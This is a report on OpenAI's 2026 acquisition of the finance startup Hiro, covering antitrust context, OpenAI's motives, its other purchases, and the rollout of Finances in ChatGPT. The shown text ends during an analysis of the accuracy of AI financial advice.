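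Cunningham and colleagues tested the idea on pharmaceutical companies, whose projects go through recorded stages, so an outsider can see when development stops. They found that the development rate fell by 23.4% for acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own. The effect was concentrated where the buyer faced little competition, and they rejected the explanation that buyers were simply dropping weaker projects. They conservatively estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in the sample were killer acquisitions, or about 50 a year.

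Hiro does not fit this pattern well. Its product was a free test version that had been on the market for about five months and earned no subscription income. OpenAI had no established financial planning business to protect, and closing Hiro left rivals such as Origin free to pick up its users. Hiro also paid OpenAI to use its models.

Hiro's small size does not rule out the theory, which is about young projects that might grow. Bloch had built Digit up to 600,000 paying members, and OpenAI previewed its own personal finance feature only a month after the purchase, so it was presumably already working on a product that would overlap with Hiro's. Still, OpenAI more likely wanted the team's help with that product than feared a ten-person company with a free app. An internal document describing Hiro as a threat would change that assessment, but none is public.

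### Did the government have to know?

US law requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing large mergers, so the agencies can investigate first. The minimum deal size for this requirement rose to $133.9 million on February 17, 2026, according to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). Deals of up to $535.5 million require notice only if the companies are also large enough, which for a software startup generally means having at least $26.8 million in assets.

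The Hiro deal probably fell below these limits, but the price and Hiro's assets are unknown. The agencies keep notifications confidential, so the lack of a public filing doesn't show whether the deal was reported. A price just under the limit would not be reassuring in itself, because *Killer Acquisitions* reports that such acquisitions are unusually common just below the thresholds for antitrust scrutiny.

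The FTC's first known public statements of its current interest in acqui-hires came in January 2026. On January 15, Commissioner Mark Meador said the agency could examine talent deals even when the companies had not filed a notification, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The next day, Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in an interview that the FTC was beginning to check whether companies were using acqui-hires to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) reports that he ruled out a "one-size-fits-all rule" on when companies must report such deals but left room for new guidance.

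On March 25, nineteen days before Bloch announced the sale, the two agencies asked for public comments on their merger notification rules. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) raised concerns about unreported deals that leave a startup in existence but unable to compete, and asked whether the rules adequately cover acqui-hires.

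This concern is mostly about reverse acqui-hires, in which a large company hires a startup's key people and licenses its technology while the startup carries on without them. *Acquihires and Labor Markets* (McKee and Alhorr, 2026) distinguishes these from traditional acqui-hires, in which the startup winds down. Hiro's closure makes its deal the traditional kind.

Fridman (2026), in the University of Chicago Law Review, argued that reverse acqui-hires are really acquisitions of a startup's know-how. She suggested that regulators consider the price, the number of staff who move and what happens to the startup's operations afterward. All of Hiro's staff moved and its app closed, so the deal was a complete takeover by the last two measures. Whether a regulator would care probably depends on the price, which is unknown.

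Ferguson's comments to MLex (2026) in June suggest a small deal would not interest him much. He said acqui-hires had existed in Silicon Valley since at least the 2000s but "were always very small", and that the billion-dollar ones made him nervous. He also thought killer acquisitions were especially hard to identify in AI, where companies were more likely to buy technology to improve their own products than to eliminate a rival.

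### What users lose

Even a harmless acquisition can leave users worse off. Coyle told Carnegie Council about Stanza, an app on which he had bought books. After Amazon acquired it, updates effectively stopped, and when his iPhone's operating system changed, he could no longer open the books.

Cselle's customers did better than Hiro's users. Google removed reMail from the app store, but people who had bought it could keep using it because it ran on their phones. Google and Cselle also released the code, which other developers turned into about half a dozen similar apps. Hiro depended on the company's servers, so its users could not keep using it after it closed. They had paid nothing, so they mainly lost the time they had spent on their plans and the ability to update them.

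Coyle responded to complaints about closures by saying that most acqui-hired startups would have shut down anyway. Primack reported that Coyle and Polsky had found that the vast majority could not have raised more money. If that was true of Hiro, the sale did its users little harm, and a startup that had run out of money might have given them less than thirty days to export their data.

There is no evidence that Hiro was in that position. Bloch was planning a paid subscription a few months before the sale, and a founder with his record and investors could plausibly have raised another round. Cselle sold reMail even though he thought it could have succeeded on its own, because Google offered him financial security and the chance to work on Gmail, which had hundreds of millions of users. Bloch also gave scale as his reason for selling. Hiro's bank balance and user numbers are not public, so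 it is unclear whether he had a realistic alternative.

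## Why did OpenAI want a personal finance team?

Ethan Bloch said he sold Hiro for scale, which explains why he wanted to join the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed the purchase without giving a reason. The most likely reason is that it was already preparing a finance feature for ordinary ChatGPT users and wanted people who had built something similar. It may also have wanted help with its tools for banks, expertise for training its models, or a way to keep up with rivals.

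OpenAI didn't need one overriding reason to buy Hiro, because a ten-person startup was a small expense. OpenAI had raised $110 billion in late February, according to Pipeline Road's *OpenAI's 2026 Acquisitions Approach 2025 Levels* (2026). Even if Hiro cost $50 million, the top of the range that Coyle cited for acqui-hires in 2012, that would be less than 0.05% of the amount raised.

### What ChatGPT's users were asking

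More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about matters such as budgets, investments and financial goals, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has said that more than 75% of its users ask finance questions every month (PYMNTS's *Perplexity Uses Plaid to Personalize Financial Insights*). Both companies gave these figures while promoting new finance features. Neither is known to have explained what it counted, and the 75% figure would be less surprising if it included users who only looked up a share price.

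Still, the demand was clearly large. According to Banking Dive, Rudy Yang, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told American Banker that people had discussed personal finance as a use for generative AI from the beginning and that the Hiro deal reinforced this. That is true, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed specialists in April 2026, when ChatGPT had been answering questions about money for more than three years.

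The Next Web suggested that OpenAI wanted the team because budgeting, saving and paying off debts in the right order need a different kind of product from a general chatbot. Suppose someone has $1,000 to spare, a credit card that charges 24% interest and a car loan at 6%. Putting the money toward the card saves about $240 in interest over a year, compared with about $60 for the loan. Any good chatbot can explain this, but to be useful month after month, the software also has to store the person's real debts, interest rates and plan, and update the plan when a repair bill uses up the spare money. Hiro's team had spent about two years on that kind of software.

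### Roi and Intuit

OpenAI had bought a personal finance startup once before. Roi's app showed all of a user's investments in one place and had a chatbot that gave personalized investing advice, according to Engadget's *OpenAI acquires an AI-powered personal investing app*. Roi's chief executive, Sujith Vishwajith, announced the sale on October 3, 2025, and the company planned to end its service on October 15. Vishwajith was the only one of Roi's four staff members to join OpenAI, The Paypers (2025) reported, citing TechCrunch.

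Vishwajith said he would develop a personalized financial experience at OpenAI. He said this six months before the company bought Hiro and seven months before Finances in ChatGPT appeared, so it is the best public evidence that OpenAI already had a consumer product in mind. The Roi deal brought in only one person with relevant experience, so OpenAI could well have wanted a larger group by the spring.

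OpenAI then partnered with Intuit, the company behind TurboTax and the credit service Credit Karma, in November 2025. Intuit agreed to spend more than $100 million on OpenAI's models over several years and to offer its apps inside ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *Intuit to Spend Over $100 Million on OpenAI Models in New Deal* (2025). Estrada (2025) reported in Fortune that Intuit aimed to bring personalized financial advice into ChatGPT.

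PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Plaid to Connect Bank Accounts* describes later plans for the Intuit partnership, which included letting users apply for a credit card, get a tax estimate or book a session with a local tax expert. These are mostly separate tasks that come up after a person has made a decision. Hiro worked on the decision itself, such as whether a household could afford a house and still retire on time. Its small tax model overlapped with Intuit's products, but a team that could build long-range forecasts would have filled a gap in the Intuit deal.

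The timing of Finances in ChatGPT also suggests that OpenAI had started work on it before buying Hiro in mid-April. The preview came only a month after the purchase, yet it had links to more than 12,000 financial institutions, and OpenAI had worked with more than 50 finance professionals to evaluate it. The ten newcomers may have helped finish the first version, or OpenAI may have hired them mainly for later ones.

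Dylan Lerner, a banking analyst at Javelin Research, thought the Roi and Hiro deals showed AI companies moving into finance, rather than financial companies moving into AI. According to Banking Dive, he called the Hiro deal "an aggressive push into financial services" and said OpenAI was positioning itself to own more of customers' "share of mind". He presumably meant that people would take their money questions to ChatGPT first, even if they kept their money at a bank.

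Lerner's idea fits what OpenAI did next, though "aggressive" is a strong word for hiring ten people. Finances in ChatGPT can read a user's accounts but can't move money, so OpenAI gets the customer's attention without holding deposits. In *OpenAI hires a startup's staff to advance its personal finance capabilities*, EMARKETER thought banks could not match the finance features of some consumer AI tools, and advised them to concentrate on letting customers reach a real person.

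### Competition with Perplexity

Perplexity already let users link their brokerage accounts through Plaid. On April 9, four days before Bloch announced the sale of Hiro, Plaid (2026) said users could also link checking, savings, credit card and loan accounts. Perplexity could then track their spending, calculate their net worth or draw up a plan for paying off debt.

OpenAI almost certainly didn't buy Hiro in response to that announcement. Four days is very little time to negotiate an acquisition and agree on jobs for the whole staff, and Bloch had said his decision took shape over the course of talks. OpenAI could have been reacting to Perplexity's earlier brokerage feature, or the two companies may have noticed the same demand.

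Competition probably made Hiro's skills more valuable. Perplexity and ChatGPT both ended up using Plaid to reach the same network of about 12,000 institutions, so neither could gain much advantage from the connection alone. They had to compete on what their software did with the data, and Hiro specialized in turning account data into a plan.

### Tools for bankers

Based on Fidji Simo's "side quests" remark, SiliconANGLE predicted on April 14 that OpenAI was more likely to use Hiro in its tools for investment professionals than to launch a consumer planner. OpenAI had recently released a ChatGPT plugin for Excel, which could summarize a spreadsheet or create a corporate budget, and connectors to financial data from S&P Global and FactSet. SiliconANGLE noted that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had similar connectors and a version of its chatbot Claude for finance professionals.

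OpenAI previewed a consumer product 32 days after the Hiro announcement and followed with a professional product in September. SiliconANGLE was right that OpenAI would do more for professionals, but it underestimated the consumer product.

Simo's reported "side quests" remark was a poor guide to OpenAI's acquisitions. Weeks later, on April 2, OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show, and Simo announced the purchase to the staff herself. A finance feature was easier to defend as a priority than a talk show because many people already asked ChatGPT about money. OpenAI offered the feature first to subscribers on the paid Pro plan.

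The September product, ChatGPT for Financial Services, is for large institutions. OpenAI developed it with Morgan Stanley and the investment bank Evercore, starting with investment banking and research on company shares, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026). It includes financial data from several providers and can turn an analysis into a spreadsheet, a research note or a set of slides in the bank's own format. When a company reports an "adjusted" profit that leaves out certain costs, a banker can use the software to identify those costs and check the passage in the accounts that lists them.

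Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*, reported that institutions need an enterprise account and OpenAI's approval to use ChatGPT for financial services. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told reporters that OpenAI had chosen to build products for specific industries, including finance, cybersecurity and software engineering. Anthropic had introduced a version of Claude for financial analysis in July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's product, so competition is a fairly good explanation for it.

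OpenAI's product for bankers is a weaker explanation for buying Hiro. A banker valuing a company needs its accounts and figures for similar businesses, while Hiro's engine dealt with one household's salary, taxes and retirement. OpenAI credited Morgan Stanley and Evercore with shaping the product and did not mention Hiro. It also had years of contact with banks to draw on. Banking Dive reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve official in 2025 that financial firms had been among the company's earliest adopters.

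Hiro and the product for banks do share the idea that users should be able to check a figure. Hiro showed the data and assumptions behind a forecast, and ChatGPT for Financial Services links a number to its source. Bloch's team could have given useful advice on this, but Kepler and others had come up with similar designs, so OpenAI didn't need to buy a household planner to learn about it.

### Training and testing the models

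OpenAI could also have wanted the team to improve its models. AI companies often teach a model a particular kind of work in post-training, a later stage in which they show it good examples or score its answers. Fortune (2025) described an OpenAI initiative to train models in financial modeling, which involves building spreadsheets that forecast a company's results. OpenAI said in September that its work with banks would also inform post-training.

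Hiro's staff could have done something similar for household finance. The household in the earlier forecast has one correct balance after 30 years at a 5% return, so a program can check an LLM's answer without a human expert. An engine like Hiro's could produce thousands of such questions, with taxes and contribution limits included, and calculate the answers. The team had also tested new models for its own app.

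This would be a sensible use of the team, but nothing public indicates that it was the reason for the purchase. OpenAI could get expert judgment without buying a company, as it did from the 50 finance professionals who helped evaluate Finances in ChatGPT. Hiro's customer records should not have been a reason either, since Hiro had promised not to share personal data with OpenAI.

### OpenAI's other purchases in 2026

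Hiro was one of many small companies that OpenAI bought or agreed to buy in 2026. The table lists the known deals up to Hiro and the main ones after it. Each date is when the deal was announced or first reported, and some deals had not closed by then.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did | What happened to its product |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | Convogo | Software that wrote reports for executive coaches | Closed |
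| January | Torch | App that combined a person's medical records | Unclear |
| January | Crixet | Editor for LaTeX, a system for typesetting scientific papers | Probably became OpenAI's Prism |
| February | OpenClaw | AI agent with open-source code | Unclear, but others can keep developing the code |
| March 9 | Promptfoo | Security tests for AI systems | Open-source version continues |
| March 19 | Astral | Tools for programmers who use Python | Open-source tools, with the team joining Codex |
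| April 2 | TBPN | Daily technology talk show | Continues |
| April 13 | Hiro | Household financial planner | Closed on April 20 |
| July 8 | Northslope | Help for companies adopting AI | Part of OpenAI's deployment business once the deal closes |
| August 7 | NextSlide | AI tool for making presentations | Apparently closed |
| September 14 | Glass Imaging | Software that improves phone photographs | Unclear; neither company had confirmed the reported sale |
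| November 4 | Pierre | Tools for storing and reviewing code | Open-source tools continue |

The programming tools mostly fared better than the apps. OpenAI (2026) said it would keep developing Promptfoo's open-source project and add the company's technology to Frontier, its platform for building AI "coworkers". Astral's staff were to join Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding* (2026). OpenAI already used Pierre's code in Codex before buying the company. Pierre's customers can keep using its paid storage service after the sale while OpenAI works to bring the features into Codex, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026).

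OpenAI had good reason to keep these tools going. Programmers depend on them, and anyone may copy open-source code and keep developing it without its owner, so closing a popular project would lose OpenAI goodwill without removing the software. TBPN was also worth more if it kept running, because OpenAI was buying a show with an audience. OpenAI (2026) said that TBPN would still make its own editorial decisions and choose its own guests, although the show would be part of a department run by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of strategy.

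Convogo is a closer match for Hiro. *OpenAI to acquire the team behind executive coaching AI tool Convogo* (Bellan, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired Convogo's three founders to work on "AI cloud efforts" and did not acquire the company's technology. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Acqui-hires Convogo Team, Shuts Down Leadership Software Product* adds that a source described the deal as all-stock. In their farewell email, the founders argued that people get real results from AI only through tools designed for their particular work. Hiro's team had applied much the same idea to household finance.

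NextSlide is similar too. Its founder, Ahmed Beshry, wrote that he and his team were helping to build ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Picks Up AI Presentation Creator NextSlide* (2026), and his note is all that remains on the startup's website. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI buys NextSlide as it builds an office suite inside ChatGPT*, saw a pattern of OpenAI taking small teams with working products and assigning them to ChatGPT, and named Hiro and Roi as earlier cases. The pattern fits these startups well, since their apps did jobs that ChatGPT could take over, but it doesn't fit the programming tools or TBPN.

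Some later deals had different purposes. Northslope was the second purchase by the OpenAI Deployment Company, a business launched in May to help large companies use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Glass Imaging would fit OpenAI's plans for consumer devices. In *OpenAI reportedly buys AI camera startup Glass Imaging for more than $300M*, Riley (2026) connected the deal with OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase in 2025 of io, former Apple designer Jony Ive's hardware startup.

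### Was Hiro the seventh purchase of the year?

Hiro was OpenAI's eighth acquisition of 2026 by the most straightforward count, though press accounts often call it the seventh. Pipeline Road, citing the business database Crunchbase, lists six by late March: Convogo, Torch, Crixet, OpenClaw, Promptfoo and Astral. TBPN followed on April 2 and Hiro on April 13.

Pipeline Road describes Convogo as a consulting firm that builds custom AI systems, but other reports say it made coaching software. Pipeline Road may have mixed it up with another company of the same name. The six names are still useful because they show which deals a different count might leave out.

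OpenClaw is the most doubtful acquisition. Pipeline Road calls it an acqui-hire of an open-source agent and its creator, but OpenAI did not need to buy open-source code to use it and may only have hired the creator. Without OpenClaw, Hiro is the seventh acquisition. Someone could also arrive at seven by adding Hiro to Crunchbase's six and overlooking TBPN, which is easy to miss because a talk show is an unusual purchase for an AI company.

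| Deals counted | Hiro's place in 2026 |
|---|---|
| All those announced by April 13 | Eighth |
| The same, without OpenClaw | Seventh |
| The same, without OpenClaw or Convogo | Sixth |
| All those announced by April 13, plus NextSlide if OpenAI bought it before Hiro | Ninth |

Leaving out Convogo as well would be consistent, since OpenAI said it was hiring Convogo's team and not buying its technology. But excluding deals made for staff might also mean excluding Hiro, depending on terms neither company has published.

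When OpenAI announced the Promptfoo and Astral deals in March, it had only agreed to buy the companies. Crunchbase includes both in its six, so its count evidently covers agreements as well as completed purchases. Counting only completed purchases would require the closing dates. If neither deal had closed by April 13, Hiro would be the sixth completed purchase, including OpenClaw.

NextSlide could raise the count. Beshry announced its sale on August 7, but PYMNTS reported that the deal happened earlier in the year, without giving a month. If OpenAI bought NextSlide before mid-April, Hiro was the ninth purchase, though nobody outside the companies could have known that at the time.

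## What did ChatGPT gain afterwards, and how much of it came from Hiro?

ChatGPT gained Finances, a feature for asking questions about linked accounts. OpenAI previewed it on May 15, 2026, and opened it to free users in the United States in October. The first version did not look much like Hiro's planner, and OpenAI has said very little about what Hiro's staff contributed. A tax estimator that OpenAI added later is closer to their earlier work.

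### How the preview worked

Only US subscribers to Pro, the most expensive consumer plan, could use the preview. They opened Finances from ChatGPT's sidebar or asked ChatGPT in any conversation to connect their accounts. ChatGPT then sent them to Plaid, where they signed in and chose which institutions to link. Roughly 12,000 institutions were available at launch, and iAfrica lists Chase, Fidelity, Schwab, Robinhood, American Express and Capital One among them.

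ChatGPT next copied in the account data and sorted the transactions into categories, which usually took a few minutes. OpenAI warns in its user help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, that a spending total may wrongly include transfers, reimbursements, credit card payments or duplicates of pending transactions. For example, suppose someone buys $2,000 of furniture with a credit card and pays the card bill from a checking account a month later. Both records show $2,000 going out, so software that counts both will report $4,000 of spending. Users can ask ChatGPT which transactions it counted, correct a transaction's category and tell ChatGPT to remember the correction.

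A dashboard then showed the user's spending, subscriptions, upcoming payments and investment performance. Users could also tell ChatGPT about things that don't appear in bank records, such as a loan from their parents or a plan to buy a car next year. ChatGPT saved these as "financial memories", a separate kind of memory that it used only in conversations about money.

After that, the user could ask questions. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026) reproduced one of OpenAI's samples, a request for a plan to buy a house nearby within five years. In OpenAI's sample answer, ChatGPT combined the user's finances with data on the Chicago housing market. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews personal finance features in ChatGPT Pro* (2026), ChatGPT could also add up what a vacation had cost across several cards, or show how monthly spending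 had changed over a year.

For these answers, ChatGPT could read balances, transactions, investments and debts. It could not see full account numbers, move money or change anything in the accounts.

### The rollout

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| May 15 | Preview opens to US Pro subscribers on the web and iOS |
| June 25 | Subscribers to Plus, a cheaper plan, get access; the feature also works on Android |
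| September 21 | Plus and Pro users can add their credit score and credit report |
| October 2 | Rollout begins to users of the free version and of Go, the cheapest paid plan |
| By early December | Tax Checkup, a tax estimator, is available on all four plans |

OpenAI dated the Plus rollout June 25 in an update to its original announcement, but posted about it on social media on June 30. Access probably began on the earlier date. The September and October dates come from *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄* (2026), OpenAI's running list of changes to ChatGPT. The launch date of Tax Checkup is unclear.

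The credit scores come from Experian, a company that keeps records of how people repay their debts. After a user proves their identity on Experian's own form, ChatGPT receives their score and report every month, even if they haven't linked a bank account. If they have linked one, the two sources may disagree. If someone pays off a $3,000 credit card balance today, the linked account will show the payment within days, but the credit report will still list the $3,000 until the lender tells Experian and the monthly update arrives. An answer about whether to apply for a mortgage could therefore depend on which figure ChatGPT uses, and OpenAI advises users to compare the dates.

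Tax Checkup estimates whether a user will owe tax or get a refund for 2026. Users provide their filing status, household, expected income and tax already paid by typing in the figures or uploading a document such as a pay stub. A user whose estimated tax is $14,000 and whose employer will have withheld $12,500 by the end of the year can expect to owe $1,500 and has time to set it aside. The estimate starts with federal income tax and may include state tax. Tax Checkup also suggests deductions and credits to look into, but it doesn't prepare or file a tax return.

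Finances was still limited to the United States in early December, but British users could get a small part of what it offers from Experian. PYMNTS's *Experian Lets UK Consumers Check Credit Through ChatGPT* (2026) reported in August that Experian's UK customers could see their credit scores through the company's app inside ChatGPT. That app is separate from Finances and doesn't give ChatGPT access to their bank accounts.

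OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people have linked an account. The 200 million figure it gave at launch counts people who ask ChatGPT about money each month, whether or not they use Finances. The number willing to link their accounts could be far smaller, and it would be a much better measure of the feature's success.

### What it still can't do

ChatGPT now offers much of what OpenAI planned to offer with Intuit, but outside Finances. Intuit has put its TurboTax and Credit Karma apps in ChatGPT for US users. The TurboTax app estimates a refund with Intuit's calculation tool and can schedule a session with a local expert, while the Credit Karma app shows members cards and loans they are more likely to get. OpenAI described Intuit support in Finances as "coming soon" in May, but according to its help page, Finances still connects only to Plaid and Experian. Users can't pay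 a bill, make a trade, change their retirement contributions or open an account through Finances. Some plugins from other companies do allow trades, but they use separate account connections and require their own confirmations.

OpenAI has also released agents that can spend money. On September 29, it introduced dots, AI assistants that keep working on a task between conversations. In November, it added ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay for a purchase after the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card and approves the payment with their face or fingerprint. Dots reached Plus subscribers on December 2, according to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies OpenAI's announcements. A dot can also warn its user about a price increase and help negotiate a lower price.

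Connecting dots to Finances would be an obvious next step, because Finances already lists the user's subscriptions and their next billing dates. OpenAI made a similar connection on November 19, when it let dots offer suggestions based on users' medical and fitness records. A person can use ChatGPT to review a credit card account and also have a dot spend money on that card, but as of December 2 OpenAI had announced no connection between the two features.

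### Finances and Hiro compared

| | Hiro in April 2026 | Finances in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account linking | Optional, through Plaid; users could also upload statements or type in figures | Through Plaid, with credit reports from Experian; users can also describe assets and debts in the chat |
| 45-year forecast | Yes | Not among the advertised features; unknown whether ChatGPT can make a consistent one on request |
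| What-if scenarios | Yes, by rerunning the whole plan | Users can ask for them; unknown whether one fixed program calculates them |
| Tax model | Income and investment taxes, as part of the long-term forecast | Estimate for the 2026 tax year only |
| Inspectable calculations | Yes, in a spreadsheet view | Partly: users can ask which data an answer used; unknown whether they can see every step of a forecast |
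| Actions | None | None |
| Price | Free during its public test | Pro subscribers only at first; free since October |

The two products overlap less than their descriptions suggest. Finances mainly shows people what has happened to their money and what bills are coming up. Its net worth chart, for example, shows past changes, while Hiro's projected net worth decades ahead.

People can still ask ChatGPT about their financial future. PYMNTS lists scenario planning among the uses OpenAI suggested at launch, and SiliconANGLE mentions budgets that cover several years. Since October, ChatGPT can also put a working calculator in an answer, so a user could change the expected return on an investment and see the result immediately. This comes close to one of Hiro's what-if scenarios, but ChatGPT may build a different calculator for each question, while Hiro used one engine for all of them.

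OpenAI hasn't said whether a deterministic engine does the math in Finances. The category totals on the dashboard could easily come from ordinary code, because adding up transactions is simple once the software has sorted them. It's harder to guess how forecasts are calculated. OpenAI says ChatGPT may cite the account data behind an answer, which helps a user check that data, but Ethan Bloch's promise of verifiable math also covered the steps from the data to the result.

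### How much came from Hiro?

OpenAI named Plaid and Intuit as partners when it announced Finances but did not mention Hiro. iAfrica reported that OpenAI, when asked about the connection, described the Hiro team's expertise as useful but did not say whether the team had built the whole feature. "Useful" could mean anything from a few weeks of advice to a large part of the code. Quartz (2026), drawing on TechCrunch's report, also left it partly unclear how much credit Hiro's team deserved.

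Only 24 weekdays passed from the announcement of the sale to the eve of the preview, which makes the larger contribution unlikely. If all ten people from Hiro had worked on nothing else, they would have put in 240 working days, or about what one person works in a year. They also had to close Hiro's app and help users with their exports. Some of them may have started helping OpenAI before the public announcement, but the short time fits the other signs that OpenAI was already building Finances when it bought the company.

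The contents of the preview also suggest that little of it came from Hiro. Spending categories, subscriptions and upcoming bills are standard in budgeting apps, and the view of a user's investments is closer to Roi's app than to Hiro's. The preview lacked the features that made Hiro unusual, including its 45-year forecast and its spreadsheet view. Roi's chief executive, Sujith Vishwajith, also had seven months at OpenAI to influence the preview, while Bloch and Rushabh Doshi had about one.

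Hiro's staff could have made a real difference to the testing, even if the product was nearly finished. The ten of them had tested models for their own app and knew how chatbots misread a household's finances. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the model behind the preview, in April (PPC Land, 2026), so it must have been checking the new model's financial answers in roughly the weeks when Hiro's team arrived. This is an inference from the dates, and nobody at either company has confirmed it.

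The Miami Herald gave Hiro more credit, describing the purchase as a source of expertise in cash flow forecasting, retirement planning and paying off debt. It argued that a specialist team together with GPT-5.5 gave OpenAI an advantage that competitors would struggle to copy quickly. Its description of the team's skills is fair, but the claim about competitors is doubtful because Perplexity had already launched similar tools without Hiro.

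Of the features ChatGPT gained, Tax Checkup is the most likely to have been built or shaped by Hiro's team. Hiro's planner asked for much of the same information, worked without a linked account and had a small tax model. By December the team had been at OpenAI for more than seven months, long enough to build a new tax model. Still, any tax estimator has to ask for filing status and income, and OpenAI has many other engineers who could have written Tax Checkup. It also covers a single year, while Hiro used taxes mainly as one step in a much longer forecast.

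An outsider could learn a little more by entering the same household into Tax Checkup many times in separate conversations. If the estimate varied while the recorded facts stayed the same, an LLM would probably be doing some of the math. A constant estimate would match Hiro's design but wouldn't show who wrote Tax Checkup. Only OpenAI or its staff can confirm that, and neither Bloch nor Doshi is known to have said publicly what he has worked on since April.

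### How people responded

The first published praise from a user appeared in OpenAI's own announcement. Richard Sohn, a psychologist who had tested the feature, said it had helped him work out a realistic monthly plan for paying off his mortgage. Because OpenAI chose which testimonials to print, his account illustrates how one satisfied user used Finances but doesn't show how common satisfaction was.

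Eric Hal Schwartz tried Finances for the technology site TechRadar a few days after Plus subscribers got access. In *I let ChatGPT look at my bank account and survived* (Schwartz, 2026), he wrote that the feature gave him a new view of how he spent his money. Finances does this best, and many people have never seen a year of their own spending in one place. Showing past spending doesn't test whether the feature can help people plan decades ahead, as Hiro's users did.

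Other reactions were wary. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account*, continues, "The pitch is convenience. The risk is everything else." Chris Powell, the head of deposits at Citizens Bank, warned in the Miami Herald about giving private financial data to a company that regulators don't supervise the way they supervise banks. He had a reason to prefer that people discuss their money with their bank, but he was right about the difference in supervision.

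Paolo Bietolini, an analytics engineer, wrote that if personal financial data became part of ad targeting, the level of profiling "would be hard to ignore". PPC Land, which covers the advertising industry, noted that ChatGPT showed ads to users of the free and Go versions but not to Pro subscribers. It also noted that OpenAI had announced no plan to use linked accounts for targeting, and that its rules at the time barred financial advertisers in sensitive or regulated fields from its ad program. The concern became more pressing in October, when Finances reached the free and Go versions.

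Plaid's chief technology officer, Will Robinson, wrote on the day of the preview that there had "never been a more exciting time" to build financial services, PYMNTS reported. He added that more than half of Americans expected managing money without AI to feel outdated soon. Plaid gains from that expectation whichever chatbot people choose, because it also supplies Perplexity (Thurrott, 2026).

Intuit and Experian have been more careful about what they hand over. Both offer their services inside ChatGPT, where a great many people already ask about money. Intuit emphasized that it still owned its customer relationships and data, that the data stayed within its own apps, and that nobody would use it to train general AI models. Experian supplies credit reports to Finances in the United States but runs its own app for British customers. Companies that keep their own apps can reach ChatGPT's users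 without merely supplying data to OpenAI's product. They still depend on OpenAI to show those apps, however, and OpenAI now has a tax estimator that competes with Intuit's.

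## How accurate is financial advice from ChatGPT and similar systems?

ChatGPT and similar chatbots usually give sensible general advice about money, but they get facts, tax rules and personal circumstances wrong often enough that people should check an answer before acting on it. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Finances with real linked accounts. The evidence comes from OpenAI's own benchmark and from studies that mostly gave chatbots typed questions or descriptions of clients.

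ChatGPT's financial advice can go wrong in four ways. Suppose someone asks how much they can invest in stocks each month toward a house deposit they need in three years. ChatGPT could start from wrong data, since OpenAI warns that some institutions share balances but not loan details or interest rates. It could make an arithmetic error when subtracting bills from income. It could make a wrong assumption, such as a 7% return every year. Or it could get all of that right and still give unsuitable advice, because stocks may fall sharply just before the person needs the deposit.

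### OpenAI's benchmark

OpenAI tested ChatGPT on difficult personal finance tasks before previewing Finances. More than 50 finance professionals, who also helped evaluate the feature, graded the answers. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model in Finances at launch, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro, available to Pro subscribers, scored 82.5. OpenAI describes the score as a weighted combination of accuracy and expert-graded quality.

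A score of 79 combines quality and accuracy, so it doesn't mean that 79% of the answers were right. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the weights or the separate scores. If the two counted equally, a model with 90 for quality and 68 for accuracy would score 79, the same as a model with 79 for both.

An average score also doesn't show how often an answer is badly wrong. A model could average 79 by scoring 79 on every task, which would make it imperfect but fairly predictable, or by scoring 100 on 79 tasks and zero on the other 21, which would mean useless or harmful advice about a fifth of the time. Someone deciding whether to empty a retirement account would want to know which of these ChatGPT resembles.

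OpenAI also didn't say how a human financial planner would score on the same tasks, so users can't compare ChatGPT with an adviser they might otherwise pay. It has released several newer models since May but does not appear to have published their scores on this benchmark. The newer models probably do better, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

### The sample savings plan

OpenAI's announcement also included a sample answer for a user with a $110,000 salary who wanted to save a little more over the next few months. ChatGPT reviewed the user's spending from February 1 to May 9, proposed a limit for most categories and estimated that the changes would save about $705 a month. But the spending figures in the same answer support monthly savings of only about $240 to $350.

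The period is 98 days, or about 3.2 months, so dividing each total by 3.2 gives the user's average monthly spending to compare with ChatGPT's limits.

| Category | Spent, Feb 1–May 9 | Monthly average | Proposed monthly limit | Saving against the average | Saving in ChatGPT's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $1,620 | $503 | $450 | $53 | $200 |
| Shopping | $1,250 | $388 | $300 | $88 | $200 |
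| Transportation | $1,450 | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries | $2,150 | $668 | $542–$650 | $18–$126 | $125 |
| Subscriptions | $420 | $130 | Cancel one or two | $30 | $30 |
| Total | | | | About $240–$350 | $705 |

The grocery limit is ChatGPT's weekly target of $125 to $150, converted to a monthly amount. For subscriptions, the table accepts ChatGPT's own estimate.

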